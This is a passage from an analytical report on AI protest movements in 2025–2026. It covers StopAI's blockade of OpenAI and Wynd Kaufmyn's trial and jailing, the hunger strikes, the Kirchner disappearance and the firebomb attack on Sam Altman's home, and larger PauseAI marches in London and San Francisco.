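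Jason added that in many places a property owner may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser. Ellen believed that the Florida Street gate opened directly onto the public pavement, so the protesters would not be trespassing, though he deferred to Kirchner on this. If he was right, OpenAI's guards would have had less freedom to remove them. The police could still have removed them, which Ellen accepted as a normal part of such protests.

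Jason had expected the police to keep releasing the protesters without pursuing charges to trial, but Ellen correctly predicted that the authorities would lose patience if the blockades continued. A judge eventually barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly violating the order. StopAI had always intended its members to keep returning until a court detained them, but it had only about four full-time members and so very few people to replace anyone detained.

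## The February 2025 blockade and the 2026 trial

On Saturday 22 February 2025, StopAI members chained shut the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street and sat down in front of them. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter already faced charges over the 2024 blockades. The new protest led to the group's first trial and a jail sentence for Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired computer science teacher who had joined them.

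### Chaining the doors

StopAI announced beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting at the doors. Police arrested three, according to KTVU's local television report *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Besides making StopAI's usual demands, protesters called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide. As with the Pentagon issue a year earlier, this gave reporters a second subject besides AGI.

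Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was building something that could kill everyone, KQED reported. Reichstadter then claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat, which was also his legal defence, and locked a steel chain through the door handles.

OpenAI called 911. *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a San Francisco District Attorney press release based on evidence from the trial, gives the fullest account of what followed. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. If they had moved, they could have made the same speeches to the same onlookers, but there would have been no trial.

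OpenAI's offices were closed that day, so the chain could have kept few people, if any, from work. Later reports omitted this detail. In *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, a report for the radio station KALW, Levy (2025) wrote that the activists had chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from going to work. According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site ynet, the police asked the activists to let workers into the building. These accounts made a largely symbolic protest sound like a real stoppage, which probably helped StopAI's publicity.

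### Reichstadter's hunger strike

While the charges were pending, Reichstadter turned to a lawful tactic, a hunger strike. On 1 September 2025 he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and stopped eating. He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to meet him, acknowledge the danger of AI and call for an end to its development. Morgan reported that Reichstadter had left StopAI in August after internal disputes, so the strike was his own, although journalists often attributed it to the group.

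Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later, and Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued. Reichstadter took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He later said he ended his strike because his "body was beginning to shut down". Neither Amodei nor DeepMind responded.

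A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* agreed that Anthropic was the more safety-conscious company but still thought it the better target, because StopAI was already in trouble at OpenAI, which would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner. The commenter also thought that a hunger striker at the entrance might start an argument inside Anthropic, since many employees there cared about safety. There has been no public sign of such an argument, though outsiders might not hear of one.

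A critic of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a hunger strike can work by forcing its target to act or by attracting public attention. The critic thought the strike could not force Anthropic to act and was unlikely to attract attention, because AI safety was not close to becoming a salient issue. The critic expected it to impress mostly people who already agreed with it.

The critic was right about Anthropic but underestimated how much attention the strikes would get. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered them, and these outlets reach many readers outside the circles that discuss AI risk. Nobody measured whether those readers thought more about AI afterwards.

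On 2 December 2026, Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that another hunger striker, Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of his strike outside Anthropic. Pho saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

### What the necessity defence requires

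Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner told KQED that they were taking the charges to court to draw attention to their cause. StopAI said a jury of ordinary people would consider the threat of extinction from AI for the first time in history. The jury would consider that threat only if the defendants could use the necessity defence. Otherwise, jurors would decide only whether the defendants had blocked the doors and refused to leave.

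California's standard jury instruction on necessity requires a defendant to prove six things:

- She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
- She had no adequate legal alternative.
- Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- She actually believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person in her position would have believed so too.
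- She had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

The defendant has to show that each of these is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors must provide. A judge can keep the defence from the jury if there is too little evidence for it.

Kaufmyn could easily meet some of these requirements. She had not helped create the danger, and few people who heard her doubted her sincerity. A locked door might trap someone in a fire, but that risk is small compared with human extinction.

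The emergency was harder to establish. Kaufmyn feared that only one to three years might remain, but in court an emergency usually means something more immediate, such as a fire or an attack in progress.

The prosecution could also point to legal alternatives. The police had offered to let the protesters demonstrate a few feet away, and PauseAI US was lobbying Congress for a pause. StopAI could answer that lawful protest was inadequate because it had not stopped OpenAI, but the blockade had not stopped OpenAI either. A reasonable person might well believe that AI could kill everyone and still not believe that chaining a closed office on a Saturday was necessary to prevent it. Expert evidence about the danger could help Kaufmyn defend the first belief much more than the second.

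Other protesters in San Francisco also made this argument. Particle News' *Seven activists go on trial over Golden Gate Bridge shutdown*, a news summary, reports that a trial opened in May 2026 over a four-hour blockade of the bridge two years earlier. The defence lawyers said their clients believed the blockade was necessary to save lives in Gaza. The seven faced felony charges and possible prison terms of roughly 14 to 15 years, while Kaufmyn faced misdemeanours and at most a year in jail, so StopAI's choice of target had kept its legal risk lower.

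### The subpoena for Sam Altman

The defence wanted Sam Altman to testify about the danger. Kaufmyn often cited Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us", and thought it would be "more than appropriate" for him to testify if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, climbed onto a theatre stage where Altman was talking to the basketball coach Steve Kerr. He held out an envelope and announced a subpoena, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* reports that the host stopped him, the audience booed, and a security official took the papers.

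Morgan reported that StopAI claimed responsibility on social media. The investigator, however, was a public employee delivering a court document. The incident made national news, but the boos suggest that the audience saw it as a rude interruption. People who read about a subpoena also do not learn from it why anyone should fear AI.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. The court quashed the subpoena in December, Gazetteer SF reported, and Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to issue it again. No report of the trial mentions testimony from Altman.

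Delays also reduced the benefit to StopAI. Reporters joined activists on the courthouse steps for the hearing on 21 November, less than three weeks after the incident on stage, but the court postponed the trial to 5 December. It then moved the date to 29 January 2026, and Reichstadter was still waiting in late February. Kaufmyn received the order to appear only on the Thursday before her trial opened.

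### Whether the jury considered necessity

The main defence witness known from news reports was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI. No public account describes what he told the jury. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony we had" from him.

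Russell's appearance is the best evidence that the judge, Michael Begert, let the jury consider necessity. The prosecution had to prove that Kaufmyn trespassed, obstructed a business and refused to leave, and an AI researcher has little to add on those points. His testimony would matter much more if the jurors had to decide whether she faced an emergency or whether her fear was reasonable.

A court would not necessarily let Russell discuss the danger. That spring, he was also an expert witness for Elon Musk in a federal lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its promise to remain a non-profit. The judge barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that she had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, because the technology was not on trial. Russell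 still told the court that the struggle to control AI was itself threatening humanity.

Ynet's coverage also supports the idea that Kaufmyn's jury considered necessity. It reported that the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests they were asked to decide whether it did. But ynet relied on American and British reports, and a journalist could have written the same sentence about any defendant who explained her reasons and was convicted.

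Neither point is conclusive. A judge can hear an expert and still decide that the evidence is too weak to justify instructing the jury on the defence. The District Attorney's press release does not mention necessity, and no published ruling or jury instruction appears to settle the matter. The jury probably did consider the defence, but StopAI cannot yet show that anyone was formally asked the historic question it had promised.

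Even if it was, the verdict would be little evidence of what the jurors thought of AI, because juries do not give reasons. The jurors might have accepted everything Russell told them and still convicted Kaufmyn because she could have protested from the pavement. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins nonetheless used the trial as a platform, as the campaign had, and presented the verdict as a "resounding message" that protesters may not endanger public safety as a means to an end.

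### Verdict and sentence

The San Francisco District Attorney announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026, more than fifteen months after the blockade. The jury found her guilty of all four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The name of the last charge makes the protest sound more violent than it was; the law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after the police tell them to leave.

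Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues", according to Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and assembly. Gazetteer SF did not report Begert's reasoning, but he may have dismissed the charge because the statute exempts activity that the Constitution protects. The other three convictions stood, and Kaufmyn still went to jail.

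The court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day served counted as two. It also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. If it stands, it bars Kaufmyn from protesting on the stretch of pavement that the police offered her in 2025.

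Before the trial, Kaufmyn guessed that she would get about 30 days and told Gazetteer SF that she was willing to accept the consequences. She said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans". She reported to jail on 14 August.

Kaufmyn's co-defendants did not stand trial with her. Evangelista had issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest when Kirchner missed the November hearing, and he had since disappeared. Reichstadter had been arrested at OpenAI in December, but he was out of custody by the day Kaufmyn's trial opened, when he attended her press conference. No verdict, plea or dismissal in his case appears to be public, so he may still face trial for putting the chain on the door. It is unclear why the court tried Kaufmyn alone.

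### Who covered the case

About 20 StopAI members, most dressed in red, held a press conference on the steps of City Hall an hour before Kaufmyn was due in court. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told them AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice and said many people were probably watching online.

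The conviction attracted some local coverage, including Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026). Kaufmyn's jailing two months later attracted far more. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026), in The San Francisco Standard, describes her altering an old pair of jeans and chatting with reporters on the eve of her surrender, which was also her 69th birthday. She wanted publicity, and was collecting coffee and doughnuts for a send-off at the courthouse.

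Within four days the story had appeared in Britain, in IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), and in the Middle East, in the ynet report and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). On 20 August, the US national news programme Democracy Now! used her case to introduce a discussion of superintelligence.

The table gives the known coverage of each stage. It is probably incomplete, especially for the larger stories.

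| Event | Outlets known to have covered it |
|---|---|
| Chaining of the doors, February 2025 | KTVU, KQED, San Francisco Chronicle |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Business Insider, Futurism, The Verge, The San Francisco Standard |
| Subpoena on stage, November 2025 | Quartz, The Daily Beast and other national outlets |
| Press conference before the trial, 2026 | Gazetteer SF |
| Conviction, June 2026 | Local News Matters |
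| Jailing, August 2026 | The San Francisco Standard, IBTimes UK, ynet, Al Bawaba, Democracy Now! |

StopAI had expected the trial to be its platform, but journalists were more interested in the punishment. A retired teacher going to jail at 69 is easy to describe in a headline, whereas a trial requires a reporter to sit in court for days. The press also had weeks of notice before the jail term began. AI protest was already in the news that week because police had arrested 13 students for a two-hour occupation of OpenAI's Washington office four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

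Kaufmyn appears to be the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI, though outlets mostly wrote that she was "believed" to be the first. Headlines called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already spent at least one night in jail after his December arrest. Her case made a better news story than his because she had been convicted and was an unlikely prisoner.

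Some of the coverage also reported her argument. The Israeli report explained what superintelligence is and why StopAI thinks nobody can guarantee control over it. Al Bawaba's shorter article listed her convictions but hardly explained her fears. Both reproduced a social media post quoting Kaufmyn's complaint that AI executives know the dangers and carry on anyway. The post was by Greg Colbourn, a donor to PauseAI US, which, unlike StopAI, keeps its protests lawful.

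StopAI could not easily repeat this success. The next member to go to jail will not be the first, and a longer sentence would be a much greater sacrifice than a week in jail. The publicity depended on someone who was retired, unafraid of a criminal record and willing to wait eighteen months, though it did not require many people.

### From OpenAI to City Hall

By the time of the sentencing, StopAI was shifting its focus from AI companies to local politicians. It held its last public event of 2025, "A Vigil for Humanity", at San Francisco City Hall. Members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies.

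The group had also softened its message. Its earlier banners had included "AI Will Kill Us All", but Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in autumn 2025, thought people who become too frightened "just kind of shut down". Kaufmyn told Morgan that StopAI now also talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons, job losses and AI's use of resources. Members of Extinction Rebellion were advising it on how to build a healthier organisation.

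To argue necessity at the trial, Kaufmyn had to convince a jury that extinction was an emergency, just as her colleagues were trying to frighten people less. Surveillance and job losses are easier to explain to the public, but they would hardly excuse chaining a company's doors.

StopAI announced Kaufmyn's sentence at City Hall, again to a crowd of about 20. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said of the legislators inside. She hoped to persuade all the city's supervisors, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman. She knew him from her years as a labour organiser at City College, and he had once attended her divorce party.

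The supervisors cannot impose a permanent international ban on AGI, but they could pass a resolution supporting one. A supervisor who knows Kaufmyn personally is more likely than Altman to listen to her. Seeking a resolution would make StopAI's work resemble the lobbying that PauseAI US had been doing since 2024, though Kaufmyn would have a criminal record when she met the supervisors.

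## Threats and violence in 2025 and 2026

Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, and Wynd Kaufmyn stood trial without him. StopAI had just expelled Kirchner, accused him of assaulting a fellow member and warned that he might be dangerous. Five months after Kirchner disappeared, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. No court is known to have convicted either man of violence, but critics asked whether the pause movement's warnings or lawbreaking had encouraged them.

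### Kirchner's expulsion and disappearance

The dispute began on Sunday 16 November 2025, at a meeting to plan a demonstration. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, StopAI's newly elected leader, said that Kirchner disagreed with the others about wording and walked out. Hall wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did. According to Hall, Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Kaufmyn did not see the alleged assault but went to hospital with Hall afterwards.

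StopAI said in a public statement on 22 November that Kirchner had accepted responsibility for the assault but had also renounced nonviolence. According to the statement, his behaviour made Hall fear that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. StopAI said it had kept him away from the money, told the police about its concerns and expelled him. It added that members were still in contact with him on Thursday evening and did not think he had a weapon or any means of getting one.

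Before dawn on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he had left StopAI. He then missed a court hearing on his blockade charges. Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop still there. They contacted the police again and warned security staff at the major AI companies.

Shortly before 11 am, someone called 911 about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices, WIRED reported. On a police scanner recording, an officer or dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. Callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", according to Goldman. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside and sent them three pictures of him. It told anyone leaving to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo. A senior member of the security team also told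 staff there was no sign of an active threat.

It is unclear whether Kirchner threatened OpenAI. StopAI said it knew of no specific threat, and his former colleagues had made several of the 911 calls, so the police and OpenAI may have been relying largely on the fears of the same few people. Those fears were a good reason to lock the doors, but they do not establish what Kirchner said or intended.

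Some later coverage made the allegation more serious. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that Kirchner had wanted StopAI's money to buy a weapon. StopAI had said only that he wanted the money and that his victim feared he might get a weapon. The magazine acknowledged that the man in the 911 call might not have been Kirchner.

Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in StopAI had seen Kirchner by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened. *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), a July 2026 article on the Israeli news site ynet, still described his disappearance as a mystery and reported that American security agencies were worried about opponents of AI turning to violence. There appears to be no public record of a later sighting, or of any charge over the alleged assault or threats.

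### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 am on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set an outer gate on fire. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), police say Moreno-Gama threw it and within an hour was threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. He also allegedly struck the building's glass doors with a chair before police arrested him there. The attack injured nobody.

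Local News Matters reported that officers found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning", which Moreno-Gama had apparently written. Federal authorities said the document advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. According to the federal complaint, he had also written about "our impending extinction".

San Francisco prosecutors charged him with offences including attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Federal prosecutors accused him of travelling from Texas to kill Altman. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026) reported that they charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered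 firearm. US law counts incendiary bombs as firearms for this purpose, so the firearm charge may refer to the Molotov cocktail.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the police later considered whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, though the call is only slight evidence of a conspiracy. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper also found a gun in a hotel room registered to him.

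After a hearing on 8 July, Deputy Public Defender Diamond Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). California judges can grant some mentally ill defendants diversion, which means treatment instead of trial. The defence had been seeking diversion in June. In July the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that qualified him, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for the time being.

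The FBI had called the attack "planned" and "targeted". That does not rule out Ward's account, because a person with psychosis can still make plans. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Its outcome does not appear to be public.

### How the groups were connected to the two men

Kirchner had belonged to PauseAI before he co-founded StopAI. Moreno-Gama's connection was much weaker, and both groups said he had never been a member.

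Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI told Goldman that none contained an explicit call to violence. In one, dated 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer urging people to email their legislators could have written the same thing, though it looks ominous after the attack. Elmore said that PauseAI US organised its volunteers elsewhere and that Moreno-Gama had taken no further steps to join.

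Moreno-Gama had also joined StopAI's public forum, where he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" StopAI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that Moreno-Gama then stopped posting, several months before the attack. This account comes from StopAI, which had good reason to show that its moderation worked.

The moderator's answer kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have ended StopAI's only contact with someone who was considering violence. His question was a weak warning sign. He had not named a target or threatened anyone, so the police could probably have done little with a report. StopAI could give the police much more information about Kirchner because its members had worked with him for over a year.

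### How the groups responded

StopAI seriously risked its reputation by publicly naming its own co-founder as a possible danger. City Journal, otherwise a harsh critic, gave it credit for alerting the police. Members had first called the police the day after the alleged assault, but the call had no result. StopAI then handled the matter privately for several days. Kirchner had apologised and the situation seemed manageable, even though he had told Hall he was finished with nonviolence.

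StopAI ended its public statement with a message to Kirchner: "We care about you." It told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he could not come back from, and added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this slogan was inappropriate when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might attack them, and argued that he must never work on AI issues again. Another thought StopAI presumably meant that he had not yet really hurt anyone, but StopAI had just accused him of assault.

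Kaufmyn made a similar appeal at her press conference in June 2026. She turned to the livestream camera, asked Kirchner, who was missing, to get in touch, and said she hoped they could all "go forward in unity". Her appeal might encourage him to come home, but it also made his expulsion look less final.

PauseAI US condemned all threats and violence after the OpenAI lockdown, and pointed to its checks on signs and volunteers. Both groups also condemned the attack on Altman's home. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and reporters began asking her about Moreno-Gama when she landed. She told Goldman that PauseAI US, which bans lawbreaking, had been "really smeared" by the association.

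StopAI also tried to distance itself from its past, announcing on X on 14 April that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. Reichstadter's status was less clear. Morgan had reported that he left in August 2025, but KQED still described him as a member that December, and in June 2026 Gazetteer SF called him perhaps the most radical and best-known activist "currently affiliated" with StopAI.

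Reichstadter was Kaufmyn's co-defendant, so he had a reason to attend her press conference even if he no longer belonged to the group. The reporter may have assumed he was still a member. But Reichstadter also spoke into the microphone there, two months after StopAI said it had removed him. If StopAI wanted outsiders to notice the break, it had to make it visible at its own events.

### The argument over responsibility

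Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. She cited *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, the 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but thought Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom". She saw the November lockdown as a warning that the movement failed to heed.

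City Journal made a similar argument about StopAI in particular. It described a series of protests called "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die", including one where a performer dressed as an OpenAI robot pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. PauseAI US would not have allowed this at its own protests.

The documents that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama suggest he believed that extinction was near, which gives Weiss-Blatt's argument some support. But he could have got that belief from many places. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Altman himself has warned of the danger. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, the warnings may have influenced whom he attacked without causing his illness.

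Weiss-Blatt's argument also raises the question of what campaigners should do instead. People who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone can hardly be expected to keep quiet, and if they are right, silence would be far more dangerous. They can still choose to describe the risk, admit the uncertainty and suggest lawful action. Reichstadter's 2024 remark about putting a bullet through AI developers' heads did none of this, and StopAI could have dropped such language without weakening its case for a ban.

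Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned Goldman against conflating groups that want to use violence to destroy technology with those that want to regulate or pause it. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He compared them to the Luddites, the English textile workers of the 19th century, who in his account turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about machinery. He recommended engaging with AI's critics, because ignoring them can lead to resentment and, at the margins, extremism.

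Kirchner's case partly fits this account. Hall said Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and no longer thought nonviolence was working. It is harder to say that governments were ignoring Moreno-Gama's concerns, since Elmore was on her way to discuss them with members of Congress the week he allegedly attacked Altman's home. He may not have known that, or he may have thought it was far too little.

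Grievances other than fear of extinction can lead to violence. Also in April 2026, an unknown attacker fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "no data centers", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). If the note was sincere, the attacker was angry about data center construction, which neither PauseAI nor StopAI had made its main cause.

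Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's five co-leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made their work more important, because nonviolent organising would "give people something other than violence to do". Kirchner's case doesn't fit her argument well, since he had spent more than a year organising blockades before he allegedly gave up on nonviolence. Moreno-Gama, as far as anyone has reported, never joined a protest. Sizemore could be right about many other people, but news reports wouldn't cover someone who joined a sit-in and never became violent.

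### Whether lawbreaking raises the risk

Civil disobedience could lead to violence if people who see no result from it escalate. It could also attract people who were already willing to go further. Kirchner's history is consistent with both explanations. He went from rallies to blockades in 2024, and allegedly to violence a year later. But Elmore says Kirchner wanted to take illegal action while he was still in PauseAI, so StopAI's blockades may not have changed him much.

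Moreno-Gama's case does not support either explanation. He is not known to have taken part in a blockade, and he had spent about two years on the chat server of a group that forbids lawbreaking. His time there also does not show that lawful protest leads people to firebombing.

StopAI had about 19 members and volunteers, so one alleged case of violence is about 5 per cent. If they were a random sample of people who join such groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.1 to 26 per cent. That range is too wide to be useful, and the sample is not random, since people are asking about StopAI because of Kirchner. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter took part in the same campaign and continued to advocate nonviolence. The San Francisco District Attorney did not accuse Kaufmyn of attacking anyone.

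To find out whether blockades raise the risk of violence, researchers would have to follow many activists with similar beliefs, both in groups that break the law and in groups that do not. They would also need to know who was inclined to violence before joining.

Elmore's decision to expel Kirchner made it easier for PauseAI US to distance itself from him later but could not make him less dangerous to others. He then helped lead a much smaller group, where fewer people could restrain him, but they knew him well enough to notice a change and warn his possible targets. Nobody in either group seems to have known Moreno-Gama well enough to do the same.

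## Larger protests and lobbying in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2026 many more people were protesting about AI than in 2024, and a large share of them belonged to neither PauseAI nor StopAI. PauseAI's London protests had grown from about 20 people in May 2024 to several hundred. StopAI, which had parted with both its founders in 2025, still drew about 20 people.

### Opinion and salience since 2024

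Most Americans were already wary of AI in 2023, and their opinions do not seem to have changed much since. In October 2023 PauseAI's organisers cited figures of over 70 per cent support for slowing AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 per cent held that view in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The questions differed, so the lower figure does not mean that concern had fallen.

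Fear for jobs did grow. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The share had been 22 per cent in August 2023, so all of the increase since then came in the last year.

The importance Americans give to AI is harder to compare. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29 per cent of Americans named government as the country's most important problem and 20 per cent named immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. AI was not among the leading answers, but technology drew 1 per cent or less in 2024, so AI's share could have risen to several times that level and still been far below them. In late October, voters' top priorities for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare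 and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

People's behaviour changed more visibly. In September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), the news was full of AI agents hacking companies, and an Anthropic researcher warned of a greater than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, though that number probably came from the campaign. Still, someone who looks for a campaign and joins it must have the issue on their mind, whereas someone who agrees with a pollster may not.

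### The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a group called Pull the Plug led a march through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a story editor in film, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. They wanted citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops.

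Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* estimated the crowd at 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion after the march. A volunteer's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), put the number in the thousands. The estimate of 300 is much more credible, because even PauseAI claimed only "more than 300" in a press release that called the march the largest ever held specifically about AI.

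The march was about 15 times the size of the May 2024 protest in London, but PauseAI did not bring all the marchers. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the two main groups as equally represented, which would mean that PauseAI brought about 150 people.

The marchers came for very different reasons. Some told Transformer that people mostly used AI for frivolous things such as making memes, and that using it might weaken their thinking. Three picture-book authors and illustrators objected to companies copying their work, and one had spent six hours making a flag about it. Many marchers mentioned data centres and their water use. A computer scientist doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still came because he feared extinction.

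Transformer's reporter expected everyone to be discussing that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but the marchers interviewed had not followed it. The organisers had evidently reached people who don't usually follow AI news. By contrast, one attendee at PauseAI's San Francisco protest in October 2023 already knew roughly four in five of the others.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down", but their demands differed more than this suggests. PauseAI wanted AI companies' chief executives to publicly back a pause as a first step towards binding international rules, while Pull the Plug wanted democratic control of existing products. A musician at the march suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI, which would not necessarily stop anyone from training a more powerful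 model.

PauseAI UK accepts this breadth as a way to recruit. Its director, Joseph Miller, regards job losses and autonomous weapons as serious concerns and a "stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction. He relies partly on the group's name to stop its message from drifting, since an organisation called PauseAI would find it hard to stop asking for a pause.

The coalition's members organised their next big London marches separately. PauseAI led one from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led another along much the same route. Pull the Plug invited anyone concerned about AI to the December march, but its announcement listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright, discrimination and environmental damage, and did not mention extinction.

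### Stop the AI Race in San Francisco

Michaël Trazzi, who had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025, organised the main San Francisco marches of 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race. On 21 March, protesters walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people outside Anthropic, while *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Tech Newsday, 2026) put the turnout at nearly 200, including academics, former AI lab employees and members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. Stop the AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having gone, which may be the source of the higher figure.

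The marchers' only demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory also pauses. This condition addresses an objection that PauseAI itself had raised in 2023, that a company which stops alone loses ground to its competitors. Executives who make the promise don't have to pause until all the others have, so it is easier to obtain than an unconditional promise. But it achieves less, because if one company refuses, the rest are free to continue. Someone would also have to decide which laboratories count as major and check that each had really stopped.

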